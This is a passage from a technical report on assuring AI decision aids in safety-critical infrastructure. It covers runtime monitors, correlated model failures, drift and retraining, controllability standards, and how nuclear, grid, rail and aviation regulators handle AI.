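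| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal state | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The operating-domain and unfamiliar-input monitors rejected wrong outputs only slightly more often than correct ones. Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have worked almost as well. All three monitors together caught about half the errors, but the outputs they accepted were still wrong nearly as often as without monitoring. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

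The unfamiliar-input monitor did better on some artificially degraded images. For example, it rejected every image with strong noise, but it caught only about 16 percent of the errors caused by moderate frosted-glass blur. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the failures it covers.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a much higher detection rate for a monitor that enforces a written rule. In a driving simulator, a neural network had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of camera frames. It broke this rule in 31 of 100 runs made difficult by glare, rain, fog or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor caught 29 of these failures (94 percent) and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79 percent, and the false-alarm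 rate as high as 3.6 percent.

The experiment also favoured the monitor because the researchers defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor enforces. In both missed cases, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the AI must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of what each object is, which a monitor in a real car lacks.

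### What false alarms and missed errors do to the safety claim

A low false-alarm rate per forecast can still mean many alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), on monitoring the output of language models step by step, counts a false alarm if a safe sequence triggers the monitor at any step:

P(*s*ₜ < *c* for some *t* | the sequence is safe)

Here *s*ₜ is a safety score at step *t* and *c* is the alarm threshold. Raising *c* catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. The grid aid makes 288 forecasts a day. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, operators will see at least one false alarm on a quarter of days.

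Suppose the model misses a share *p* of overloads, the monitor catches a share *d* of these errors, and the backup fails in a share *f* of the cases it takes over. Ignoring false alarms, the share of overloads missed is:

*p*[1 − *d*(1 − *f*)]

If *p* is 1 percent, a monitor that catches 90 percent of the errors and a backup that never fails would reduce it to 0.1 percent. If the backup fails in 10 percent of the cases the monitor catches, the result is 0.19 percent. To claim the 90 percent, the company needs to test the monitor on cases where the model is wrong, because tests on correct forecasts show only how often it raises false alarms.

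A monitor's false alarms can make the complete system worse than the model alone. For example, the model alone might miss 1 percent of overloads, while the backup might miss 5 percent, whether or not the model's forecast is right. A monitor with the combined rates from the runway experiment would catch 48 percent of the model's errors but also reject 39 percent of its correct warnings. The backup would miss some of those overloads, so the complete system would miss about 2.5 percent of all overloads. With a monitor that catches 90 percent of errors and rejects 2 percent of correct warnings, the system would miss 0.24 percent.

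### Shared blind spots

Voting among models helps only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Suppose each of three models misses 10 percent of overloads, and the aid warns if at least two forecast one. If their errors were independent, the aid would miss 2.8 percent of overloads. But suppose 8 percent of overloads occur in conditions missing from all the training data, and all three models miss these. Even if their remaining errors are independent, the aid will miss 8.1 percent.

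*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, summarises the evidence that such overlapping failures are common. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial common failures. Other research found that different models' errors grow more correlated as the models become more capable. A company that buys the three best language models and has them vote may therefore get less protection than it expects.

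A learned monitor can fail in the same situations as the model it checks. Suppose developers use past forecasts to train a monitor that predicts when the model will be wrong. If the records contain no north-wind storms, the monitor has no examples of the model failing in one and cannot learn to associate these storms with errors. TR 5469 therefore expects developers who build a monitor with AI to consider how independent it is of the main system.

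Monitors for unfamiliar inputs are partly an exception, because a storm stands out when the records contain none. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) supports this for language models. Monitors trained on known safety failures often missed new kinds of failure, while a small monitor combined with a detector for unfamiliar inputs outperformed a monitor 20 times its size. However, the detector needs the relevant information. If it receives only the region's total wind power and not each wind farm's output, a dangerous day can look ordinary.

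### Why forecasts are harder to supervise than commands

If the grid aid could operate switches itself, it might propose a switching action that would load a neighbouring line to 112 percent. A supervisory system could calculate the resulting flows from current measurements and block the command, leaving the switches as they were. It could do this without any information about why the model proposed the action.

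A supervisor has no basis for blocking the forecast of 88 percent. Loads from zero to well above 100 percent are physically possible, and if the line is at 80 percent now, a rise to 88 is unremarkable. Any limit that excluded this forecast would also exclude many correct ones. To tell whether the forecast is dangerously low, the supervisor would need its own, better forecast of the load an hour from now.

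Blocking a forecast is also a poor response because it leaves the operator without information, whereas blocking a command leaves the grid unchanged. The company could add a safety margin of 20 percentage points to every forecast, which would raise 88 percent to 108 percent and trigger a warning. But every line with a forecast above 80 percent would then trigger one too.

### Physical consistency checks

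Apart from small losses, the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out. The company can check whether the model's forecasts satisfy this condition. Suppose the wind farm feeds a substation that supplies a town and two outgoing lines. Line 1 has a capacity of 500 megawatts, and the network's electrical properties send five times as much power through it as through line 2. All figures are in megawatts:

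| | Wind farm | Town | Line 1 | Line 2 | Do flows balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen | 700 | 64 | 530 (106%) | 106 | Yes |
| Error on one line | 700 | 64 | 440 (88%) | 106 | No, 90 missing |
| Wrong split between lines | 700 | 64 | 440 (88%) | 196 | Yes |
| Wind power too low | 592 | 64 | 440 (88%) | 88 | Yes |

The balance check catches only the error on one line. A full power-flow calculation would also catch the wrong split, because it includes the properties of both lines. Neither would catch the last error, in which a wrong wind forecast leads to consistent line loads. To find that error, the company needs a wind forecast from another source.

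Consistency checks are still worth running because they need little computation and do not depend on the training data. But they show only that the predicted events could occur together.

### Comparing forecasts with measurements

The company can compare each forecast with the measured load an hour later, when the model has already made 12 more forecasts. In a ten-hour storm, this comparison cannot help during the first hour, but it can reveal during the remaining nine that the model is unreliable.

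This check works better for missed overloads than for false warnings, because operators who act on a warning change the load that the company would have measured.

The company can check the forecast before the full hour has passed. Suppose the load on the line rises steadily from 70 to 106 percent. It passes the forecast of 88 percent after 30 minutes and reaches 100 percent after 50, so an alarm at 88 percent gives 20 minutes' warning, less than the 30 required earlier. Allowing for a forecasting error of 5 points delays the alarm until 38 minutes and cuts the warning to 12. If the load jumps because a neighbouring line fails, the check gives no warning. The aid therefore needs several checks, and the operator needs a procedure for cases in which none of them gives enough time.

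### Handing over control under ISO/IEC TS 8200

Someone or something has to take over when a monitor rejects the model's output. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, is a technical specification on designing and testing this kind of intervention. The controller can be a person or another system, such as the supervisor in the train example. An AI system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

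- It can represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which change its state.

TS 8200 treats a transfer of control as two processes: one controller releases the points where it can intervene, and another takes them over. Suppose an automatic aid releases the switches at 14:02 and the operator confirms taking them over at 14:04, so that nobody controls them for two minutes. Designers can avoid this gap by having the aid keep control until the operator confirms, if it is still fit to do so. Otherwise, a conventional backup has to control the switches until then.

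The specification also covers the cost of a transfer and the uncertainty during it, and sets separate requirements for systems that keep learning. These topics suit an aid that takes actions, but for an aid that only informs, the first condition is the hard one to meet. An operator can switch the aid off at any time, but has little reason to do so while it displays 88 percent and a normal operating status.

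ISO/IEC also counts uncertain states as unsafe. Taken literally, this definition would make a forecasting model unsafe whenever nobody can tell whether its forecast is right. A company applying it has to decide how much uncertainty to accept, preferably before the aid enters service.

### Data drift and concept drift

Drift is a change after training that makes a model less accurate. Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs *x*, written P(*x*), while concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct output *y*, written P(*y* | *x*).

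The new wind farm causes data drift when it produces combinations of flows that the training data lack. Replacing a sensor with one that reads slightly higher can also cause data drift. Concept drift might occur when the company opens a new line elsewhere. In the earlier linear formula, every additional 100 megawatts from the wind farm added 31 megawatts to the flow on a line. After the new line opens, the same 100 megawatts might add only 24 to the flow on that line, even though the inputs look the same.

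TR 5469 describes concept drift inconsistently. According to its definition, concept drift comes with a change in the distribution of the inputs. But in its example, the inputs stay the same while a machine runs faster than before, so a person has to keep a greater distance from it. The example matters more for monitoring, because an input monitor cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs unaffected.

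Comparing forecasts with measurements can detect concept drift, but perhaps not soon enough. When the wind farm produces 20 megawatts, the outdated formula is off by only 1.4 megawatts, or 0.3 percent of a 500-megawatt line. At 400 megawatts, the error is 28 megawatts, or 5.6 percent. The drift could go unnoticed throughout a calm summer until the first autumn storm. The company should therefore also check the model whenever changes to the grid are planned.

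TR 5469 suggests designing models that can correct for drift where retraining is not feasible. It adds that any response to drift raises new safety questions, such as when an update is safe and how to detect a failed update.

### Retraining and revalidation

IEC 61508 treats retraining as a modification. Engineers first carry out an impact analysis to identify what the change could affect. They then verify the changed software modules and any others affected. Finally, they either revalidate the complete system or carry out regression validation, which repeats earlier tests to check that the system still works as before.

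This procedure saves work for conventional software because most changes affect only a few modules. If engineers change the time display on a relay, they may not have to repeat the tests of its current limit. Retraining a neural network can change every parameter, so an impact analysis can rarely show that any of the model's behaviour is unaffected. The analysis can still reduce testing outside the model. For example, if the new version has the same inputs, outputs and display, the company may not have to test the data connections again.

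Regression validation has to compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old version warned of 20 of 24 storm overloads and the new one warns of 22. The new version may have corrected three errors and introduced one. If the new error occurs while a neighbouring line is out of service, the update may increase the risk of a blackout despite the better total.

Frequent retraining also makes the test less reliable, because each new version is another chance to pass by luck. A model that warns of 75 percent of storm overloads falls short of the required five out of six, but it has a 25 percent chance of passing a test that requires warnings for at least 20 of 24 overloads. If the supplier submits a new version with this same warning rate every month until one passes, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes within six months is 82 percent. The company should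 limit the number of attempts or add new storms to the test set.

Validating an update takes longer when operators take part. If a trial with operators takes six weeks and the supplier retrains the model every month, a new version arrives before the company has finished validating the last one. The company could repeat the trial only for changes that affect what operators see or when they can trust the decision aid, but any retraining may change when they can trust it.

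TR 5469 recommends planning during development for later changes. The safety plan should list the events that trigger changes, such as scheduled updates or detected anomalies, and include a protocol for changing the model. For the grid aid, the protocol might require each new version to run for a month on live data without anyone in the control room seeing its output. This would reveal many practical problems, but a month without storms wouldn't show how the new version performs during one. The protocol should also let the company return to the previous version, although that won't help if concept drift has made the old version wrong too.

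A supplier that hosts the model on its own computers may replace it without telling the company. The contract should fix the version and require notice of changes. The company could also detect a changed model by running the 1,000 stored inputs from the monthly hardware test every morning and checking whether the outputs differ. A language model's wording can vary from one run to the next, so the company would have to compare something more stable, such as the category the model assigns to each alarm.

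### Continuously updated evidence of compliance

A certificate describes a system on the day of its assessment. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft proposal for autonomous robots, want to supplement it with continuous measurement. The assessment defines a certified region *B* that includes the system's behaviour and the environment in which it was tested. At any later time *t*, compliance depends on the distance between the observed state *S*(*t*) and the nearest point of that region:

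Δ(*t*) = inf {‖*S*(*t*) − *b*‖ : *b* in *B*}

The distance is zero while the system stays within the region. If it exceeds an agreed margin, the operator follows a predefined response. If the system's behaviour has changed, the operator restricts, re-evaluates or suspends the system. If the environment has drifted, the system needs a new certification or a revised operating domain, because the original region is no longer a valid reference. For the grid company, the new wind farm would therefore trigger a reassessment even if the model has not changed and no forecast has yet been wrong.

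Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance directly. The formula therefore gives no more certainty than the substitutes companies would have to measure, such as error rates, sensor data and software versions. A plausible but wrong forecast might not affect any of these until the load measurements arrive.

Under their approach, one very poor reading does not immediately restrict the system, because it may come from a faulty sensor. If a second reading or other evidence confirms the failure, the next certification test must include it as a scenario. TR 5469 similarly recommends adding test scenarios based on reported incidents.

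For systems that change often, Eide and Holt propose approving a range of changes in advance, modelled on a US Food and Drug Administration scheme for medical devices. The grid company could allow monthly retraining without a full revalidation if the model's structure and inputs stay the same and its results remain within set limits for each combination of storm conditions. The limits must be set relative to the originally validated version, because if each new version only had to come within one percentage point of its predecessor, 12 updates could reduce the share of north-wind overloads the model warns of from 90 to 78 percent.

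## What nuclear, electricity, rail and air traffic authorities accept

Nuclear plants, power grids, railways and air traffic control each have their own standards and authorities. A company that has tested and validated an AI system still has to satisfy them before or while it uses the system. Nuclear and rail standards are closely related to IEC 61508. Grid operation follows reliability and security rules that contain hardly anything about functional safety. Aviation has its own certification tradition, and its authorities have written the most detailed proposals for machine learning.

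### Nuclear power

IEC 61513 adapts IEC 61508 to the instrumentation and control systems of nuclear plants. Engineers grade each function by its importance for safety, using categories A, B and C from IEC 61226 instead of SILs. Emergency shutdown of the reactor is in category A. Software for category A has to follow IEC 60880, while software for categories B and C follows the less demanding IEC 62138.

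A neural network can easily meet some of these demands. IEC 60880 favours software with predictable timing and memory use, and a typical forecasting network with fixed parameters performs the same number of multiplications for every input. It is difficult to trace each safety requirement to a part of the network's design, which is also a problem under IEC 61508.

The most useful account of what regulators expect is CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. It is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and if one of the three accepts an application, the others need not follow. The paper sorts AI systems into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person:

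| | AI informs or assists a person | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3 | Region 4 |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether a person has time to verify the AI's output before acting on it. In region 3 there is time, for example when AI helps to design or maintain a safety system. In region 4, a person might be able to verify the output in principle but not within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage.

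This is a better test for decision aids than the usage levels in TR 5469, which depend on whether the function makes decisions automatically. An operator who has two minutes to choose from a ranked list but needs eight to check it cannot verify the output in time. If a wrong choice could seriously affect safety, the aid has the defining feature of region 4, even though a person makes the final choice.

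#### Indirect effects on reactor safety

The regulators also warn that an AI system far from the reactor can affect the reactor's safety. In their example, AI analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then have more unnecessary trips, each of which can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often.

Suppose such shutdowns rise from one every two years to two a year, and that the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. A failure to shut down when needed would then occur once in 5,000 years instead of once in 20,000. The AI would make this event four times as likely even though it has no connection to the protection system. TR 5469 would place the AI at usage level C. An analysis that covered only the software's own outputs would miss the effect, because every recommendation might look sensible for the turbine.

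#### An AI aid in the control room

The joint paper describes a nuclear operator that wants to put an AI decision aid in a reactor's control room. No standard deals specifically with such an aid, so regulators would expect the operator to proceed roughly like this:

1. Choose the closest existing standards, such as those for control rooms, software and the classification of safety functions.
2. Carry out a gap analysis to find where the AI's particular features prevent their use.
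3. Reduce the remaining risk, either with AI techniques that help show how the system could fail or with conventional systems that existing standards fully cover.

An annex lists candidates for the first step, including IEC 61771, a standard on verifying and validating the design of a main control room. Such a standard helps with the display and the operator's tasks, but the gap analysis would still have to address forecasts that look normal but are wrong.

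This gap is wide in a reactor control room because operators are used to instruments they can check. They can memorise the logic circuits behind an instrument and compare one measuring channel with another, so they have good reason to trust their panels. They might also trust an AI aid on the same panel without being able to check it in a similar way. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest displaying uncertainty, adding alarms for questionable performance, and training operators to recognise an AI failure and take over.

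#### Why the architecture carries the safety claim

According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, there is currently no way to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. The first claim is too strong if taken literally, because enough failure-free tests drawn from real operating conditions can put an upper limit on that probability. But it is a reasonable description of what a regulator can rely on, since nuclear plants have few real emergencies from which to draw the tests.

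The regulators propose deriving the required integrity from the architecture. A conventional system limits what the AI can do, and the safety claim depends on that system. They also advise using the simplest technology that does the job, which often will not be AI. They consider AI very hard to justify where a failure would have very severe consequences that no conventional system could prevent.

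AI can also reduce risk. An AI-controlled machine could replace operators who handle radioactive material through the gloves of a sealed box, sparing them the radiation dose. That benefit may make the small risk of the machine damaging the box acceptable, but designers would still need a plan for recovering from such a failure.

The joint paper does not prohibit models that continue to learn, but it warns that earlier confirmation of their performance can quickly become outdated. It calls for change control, monitoring for drift and careful choice of retraining data. It also says that AI-specific nuclear standards are not expected in the near future. Slides published by the NRC show that in 2023 a group at the International Atomic Energy Agency was already planning a document on deploying AI, with guidance on verification, validation and fitness for purpose at different levels of autonomy.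 Such a document can help a plant prepare its case, but the national regulator still decides whether to approve it.

### Electricity

A power grid has no simple safe state, because cutting off supply is itself a harm. Many companies own its equipment, and its condition changes every second. The rules therefore focus on how companies operate the grid and leave them wide freedom to choose their tools.

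The central principle, called N-1, is that the grid must be able to lose any single important component without further overloads or a cascade. Suppose two identical lines, each with a capacity of 500 megawatts, together carry 600 megawatts. Each runs at 60 percent of its capacity, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 600 megawatts, or 120 percent, so the grid breaks the N-1 rule. Unless operators can relieve the overload quickly enough after a failure, they have to keep the total flow at 500 megawatts or below.

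The N-1 criterion does not use failure probabilities. It requires the grid to withstand the loss of a line, whether that line fails every year or every 50 years. A functional safety engineer would ask how often an AI forecast leads to an insecure grid, but an N-1 assessment shows only whether the grid is secure now or will be in the situation under study.

#### Rules for operation in North America

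The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves for the United States. For example, FERC approved standards on the data and models that companies need to plan and operate the grid (Federal Register, 2026). NERC and its regional partners then check whether companies comply.

Several existing rules affect an AI aid even though they do not concern AI in particular:

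- Transmission operators have to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen after the loss of a component.
- Control-room staff who direct the grid need a NERC certificate.
- Companies need procedures for judging the quality of their real-time data and assessments and for indicating it to operators.
- A separate monitor has to notify operators if the software that processes their alarms fails.

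The last rule addresses a problem from the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. Alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working without the operators noticing. A monitor that detects stopped software would have helped them, but it would not detect a wrong forecast from an AI model that is still running, such as 88 percent loading for a line that will reach 106 percent.

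The half-hourly assessment is a better safeguard because it can use measured flows and a conventional calculation. If an AI aid underestimates a future load, the assessment will reveal the danger once the flows approach an insecure state. The operator may then have minutes instead of an hour to respond, and cheaper remedies, such as asking a power station to reduce output, may be too slow.

#### Security rules and changes to a model

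NERC's security standards cover computer systems that could harm the grid within 15 minutes if they failed, worked badly or were misused. A company could argue that a decision aid that forecasts an hour ahead does not meet this definition. The argument is weaker if operators also use the aid for urgent switching decisions, and it may fail if the aid shares a protected network with the control system.

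Even for systems that fall under the rules, change control can miss a new model. The CIP-010 standard requires companies to manage changes to their systems' configuration. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the recorded baseline. If the supplier hosts the model, the company's own software, network ports and security patches can stay the same. The company would see no change request, even though its operators might receive different advice.

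FERC approved 11 revised security standards (Federal Register, 2026) that make it easier for companies to use virtual machines, which let several separate systems share one physical computer. This could make it simpler to run an AI aid separately from the control system, but operators could still act on a wrong forecast.

#### What grid operators say about AI

Grid operators mainly want AI for forecasting and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes decision support that would give operators real-time insights and recommendations at critical moments. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, is more cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies five core needs for deploying and sustaining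 AI, and concludes that the technology's potential will take time to realise.

In Europe, TenneT's GridOptions tool also only advises operators. European operating rules also contain the N-1 principle, so operators remain responsible for a secure grid whatever the tool recommends. An international working group of CIGRE, an association of power system experts, studied AI from the operators' point of view, including data overload and mental overload in control rooms.

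Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. A grid company that buys such a tool does not normally need a regulator to approve the model first. It has to keep the grid within its limits and prove to auditors that it followed the rules. These duties give the company a strong reason to avoid blackouts, but they do not set a minimum performance for the model or require a test of whether operators catch its mistakes.

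### Rail

The EN 50126 series sets out how European railways manage reliability and safety from the first concept to the end of a system's life. EN 50129 adds requirements for electronic signalling systems, including a documented safety case. EN 50716, published in 2023, covers software beside the track and on trains. It replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657.

Rail standards use safety integrity levels (SILs), and functions that keep trains apart typically need SIL 4. EN 50128 had an entry for "artificial intelligence – fault correction", like the one in IEC 61508-3, but graded it "not recommended" at all four SILs. Like the IEC entry, it did not cover uses such as a camera system that recognises people.

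Railways can often avoid the question by keeping AI outside the safety function. Whether this works depends on what the conventional equipment can detect.

#### Dispatching behind an interlocking

An interlocking is the signalling system that prevents conflicting train movements. Before it clears a signal, it checks that the route is free, the points are in the right position and the track is not reserved for another train. If an AI dispatching tool's plan would send two trains onto one section of track, the interlocking blocks the second route.

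The AI recommendations that DB InfraGO gives its dispatchers fit this arrangement. A bad recommendation may delay trains, but in normal operation it cannot set a dangerous route. The railway can therefore assess the interlocking to SIL 4 and the dispatching tool mainly for its effect on punctuality.

This argument does not cover cases where equipment has failed and a dispatcher authorises a train to pass a red signal, because the interlocking then no longer provides its full protection. In 2016 a dispatcher at Bad Aibling in Germany mistakenly gave such permission, and two trains collided head-on, killing 12 people. The accident did not involve AI, but it shows why a railway should decide whether dispatchers may use an AI display when they bypass the interlocking. If the display shows a wrong train position then, there may be no other safeguard against the error.

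Delays can also affect safety. Even when every signal is correct under the interlocking's rules, a dispatching tool might hold a crowded train in a tunnel on a hot day until passengers open the doors and walk along the track.

#### Detecting obstacles without a driver

An interlocking does not detect a fallen tree or a person on the track. A driver watches for these, so an AI system that replaces the driver takes over a task that directly affects safety. Many driverless metros avoid the need for AI by closing off the track with fences, tunnels and platform doors. This is rarely practical on a main line with level crossings and hundreds of kilometres of open track.

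If a driver stays in the cab and the AI only adds warnings, the railway can treat the AI as a decision aid and claim no risk reduction from it. Treating it this way becomes doubtful if the driver starts to watch the screen more than the track. If nobody is in the cab, the AI is part of the safety function unless another system detects obstacles.

Stopping distance limits what such a system can achieve. At the braking rate of 0.75 metres per second squared from the earlier train example, a train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour needs about 1,300 metres to stop. A camera would have to recognise a person at that distance, in rain and around curves. At 25 kilometres an hour, the train needs only 32 metres. It is therefore easier to begin with depots and slow shunting, where the AI has a clearer view and a simpler task.

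The European procedure for assessing significant changes to a railway offers three ways to justify a risk: following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The codes of practice contain little about obstacle detection by neural networks, so a developer might want to compare the AI with a human driver instead. A convincing comparison would require knowing how often drivers notice obstacles at each distance and in each kind of weather, and whether noticing them earlier would have prevented a collision.

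An independent body assesses the evidence. The European Union Agency for Railways or a national safety authority then authorises the train, depending on where it will run. The software standard requires impact analysis and renewed verification for every change to the software. A model that adjusted its parameters after each journey would bypass this procedure, so a railway should expect approval only for a fixed version.

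### Air traffic and aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how it shares work with people. A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of aviation authorities sets out four levels. The air traffic examples here are illustrative:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without a link to decisions | Sorts old radar records for research |
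| 1 | Assists a person in gathering information or deciding | Warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | Sends routine instructions while a controller supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Separates drones without a controller on duty |

Level 1 includes display and advice. The grid company's aid would clearly belong there, whereas it is unclear where it fits in the usage levels in TR 5469. EASA also stresses that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Applicants have to show that the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operation, and to cover alerts, explanations, training and how the person can override the AI.

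Assessors need both a system's EASA level and a safety assessment of what happens if the AI is wrong, because the level does not measure how much harm an error could cause. A Level 1 system that helps pilots land can contribute to a fatal accident, while a Level 3 system that inspects runway lights at night may do little harm.

#### Learning assurance

Under conventional aviation software standards, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. For learned models, EASA uses the concept of learning assurance, which it developed further in Issue 2 of its AI concept paper (March 2024). Learning assurance consists of planned activities to find and correct errors in the data and the training process, and to show that the model performs adequately on inputs that were not in its training data.

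The process extends the familiar V-shaped development model, in which design runs down one side and testing up the other, into a W. In simplified form, a developer of an aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft would do the following:

1. Define what the aid has to predict, how accurately, and in which airspace and traffic conditions.
2. Collect and label flight data, and verify that they represent those conditions.
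3. Choose the model and training method, then train it.
4. Verify the trained model with separate data, including its behaviour under small disturbances.
5. Convert the model into software for the real computer and verify that version again.
6. Independently review the data and the learning process, and show that the complete system meets its requirements.

The fifth step addresses the possibility that the deployed network has lower numerical precision than the one researchers formally proved safe. The second step comes before training because, if the records contain no thunderstorms, the developer should find out before a model learns to predict that aircraft always fly in straight lines through clear skies.

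EASA also defines the operating conditions for the whole system separately from those for its machine-learning component. An air traffic control centre may have to work in all weather, while its conflict predictor works only when flight plans are up to date. The centre then needs a way to detect when flight plans are out of date and another method for predicting conflicts in that case.

The MLEAP research project examined how developers can assess whether data are complete and representative, and whether models generalise and remain robust. The proposed methods are hardest to turn into a pass/fail threshold in these same areas. EASA can ask for sufficient robustness, but an applicant still needs to convert an acceptable rate of conflicts into an acceptable rate of model errors.

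#### Rules and standards in preparation

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act and creates a framework for later use across aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for individual areas such as aircraft and air traffic management.

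According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI function may be and excludes adaptive or continuous learning from safety-related AI. A supplier could still retrain a model outside operation and submit the new version for approval.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper. The draft adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules or knowledge). EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and describes the draft as the last concept paper in its current AI programme. The draft is a basis for future rules and does not by itself authorise aircraft or control centres to operate without people.

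Industry standards are also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, are jointly preparing ARP6983 / ED-324 on developing and assuring systems with machine learning. According to their August 2025 slides, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

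Developers do not have to wait for all of these documents. EASA has already applied its concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are additional requirements for a novel feature of a particular product. It also explores applications with companies before certification, and describes work with Boeing on an AI system for automatic taxiing and with Lufthansa on a language-model assistant for troubleshooting. These partnerships help EASA learn what evidence companies can produce, but they do not count as approval.

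#### Detecting conflicts between aircraft

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management. The evidence has to cover the controller as well as the model because the controller has little time to act on a conflict the model misses. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If the controller notices the conflict when the aircraft are 40 miles apart, just over two minutes remain before they are within 5 miles of each other, a common minimum separation.

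Airliners carry a separate collision avoidance system, similar to the relays in the grid example, that tells pilots to climb or descend at the last moment. But international rules do not let a state count this equipment when deciding what air traffic services an area needs. Likewise, a control centre should not use it to justify a weak conflict predictor.

EASA would expect the predictor to have a stated purpose and operating domain, evidence about the data, validation in abnormal and borderline cases, a link to the safety assessment, and monitoring after deployment. The requirements for AI tools used by aviation organisations depend on how much people rely on the tools. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need it if a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check.

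This rule is sensible, but it depends heavily on the verification being independent. If the predictor uses a wrong flight plan, a controller who checks its output on a screen that uses the same plan has not verified it independently.

### How the four sectors compare

The positions differ most on who has to approve a model and least on whether it may change itself in service:

| | Nuclear | Electricity | Rail | Aviation in the EU |
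|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May AI perform a safety function?** | No general ban, but very hard to justify if failure is severe and no conventional system can limit it | Operating rules do not classify AI this way | Possible in principle, but established standards give no complete method for learned models | Yes in principle, with initial limits on how critical the function may be |
| **May it learn in service?** | No general ban, but continuous change undermines earlier evidence | No specific rule for AI; change control may miss it | Not without renewed assessment of the changed software | Excluded from safety-related AI in the 2025 proposal |
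| **What role do people keep?** | Verify outputs if time allows; otherwise robust systems have to limit failures | Certified operators direct the grid | Dispatchers and drivers remain responsible unless an approved system replaces their task | Depends on the AI level, with a realistic role and training |
| **Who approves?** | National nuclear regulator | Usually nobody approves the model in advance; authorities enforce operating rules | Independent assessors, then the responsible rail authority | EASA or a national authority, depending on the product and service |

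The availability of a safe state explains part of this pattern. A railway can stop a train, and a nuclear plant can shut down its reactor. Conventional equipment can force either action whatever an AI system recommends, so regulators can base the safety claim on that equipment. The safe state may still have to be maintained. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts produces roughly 200 megawatts of heat immediately after shutdown, and the plant has to keep cooling it for days.

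Grids and air traffic have no quick equivalent. Grid operators cannot disconnect every customer whenever a forecast is doubtful, and controllers cannot stop aircraft in the air. The two sectors still regulate AI differently. Aviation authorities require approval of important equipment before use, while grid authorities mostly judge how companies operate.

Regulatory tradition better explains that difference. Aircraft manufacturers sell the same design to many airlines, so certifying it once can protect passengers around the world, and a single accident can kill hundreds of people. Every grid is different and its operator changes it constantly, so approving each forecasting tool for each grid would take far more work. Other safeguards also usually have to fail before a mistaken forecast causes customers to lose power.

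The grid approach is still lenient towards decision aids. N-1 and protection relays reduce the damage from many errors, but operators on several grids could buy the same model, face the same unfamiliar weather on the same day, and make the same error. Nuclear regulators explicitly consider this kind of common failure when several reactors use one AI system. Grid rules would benefit from considering it too, since neighbouring operators rely on one another in an emergency.

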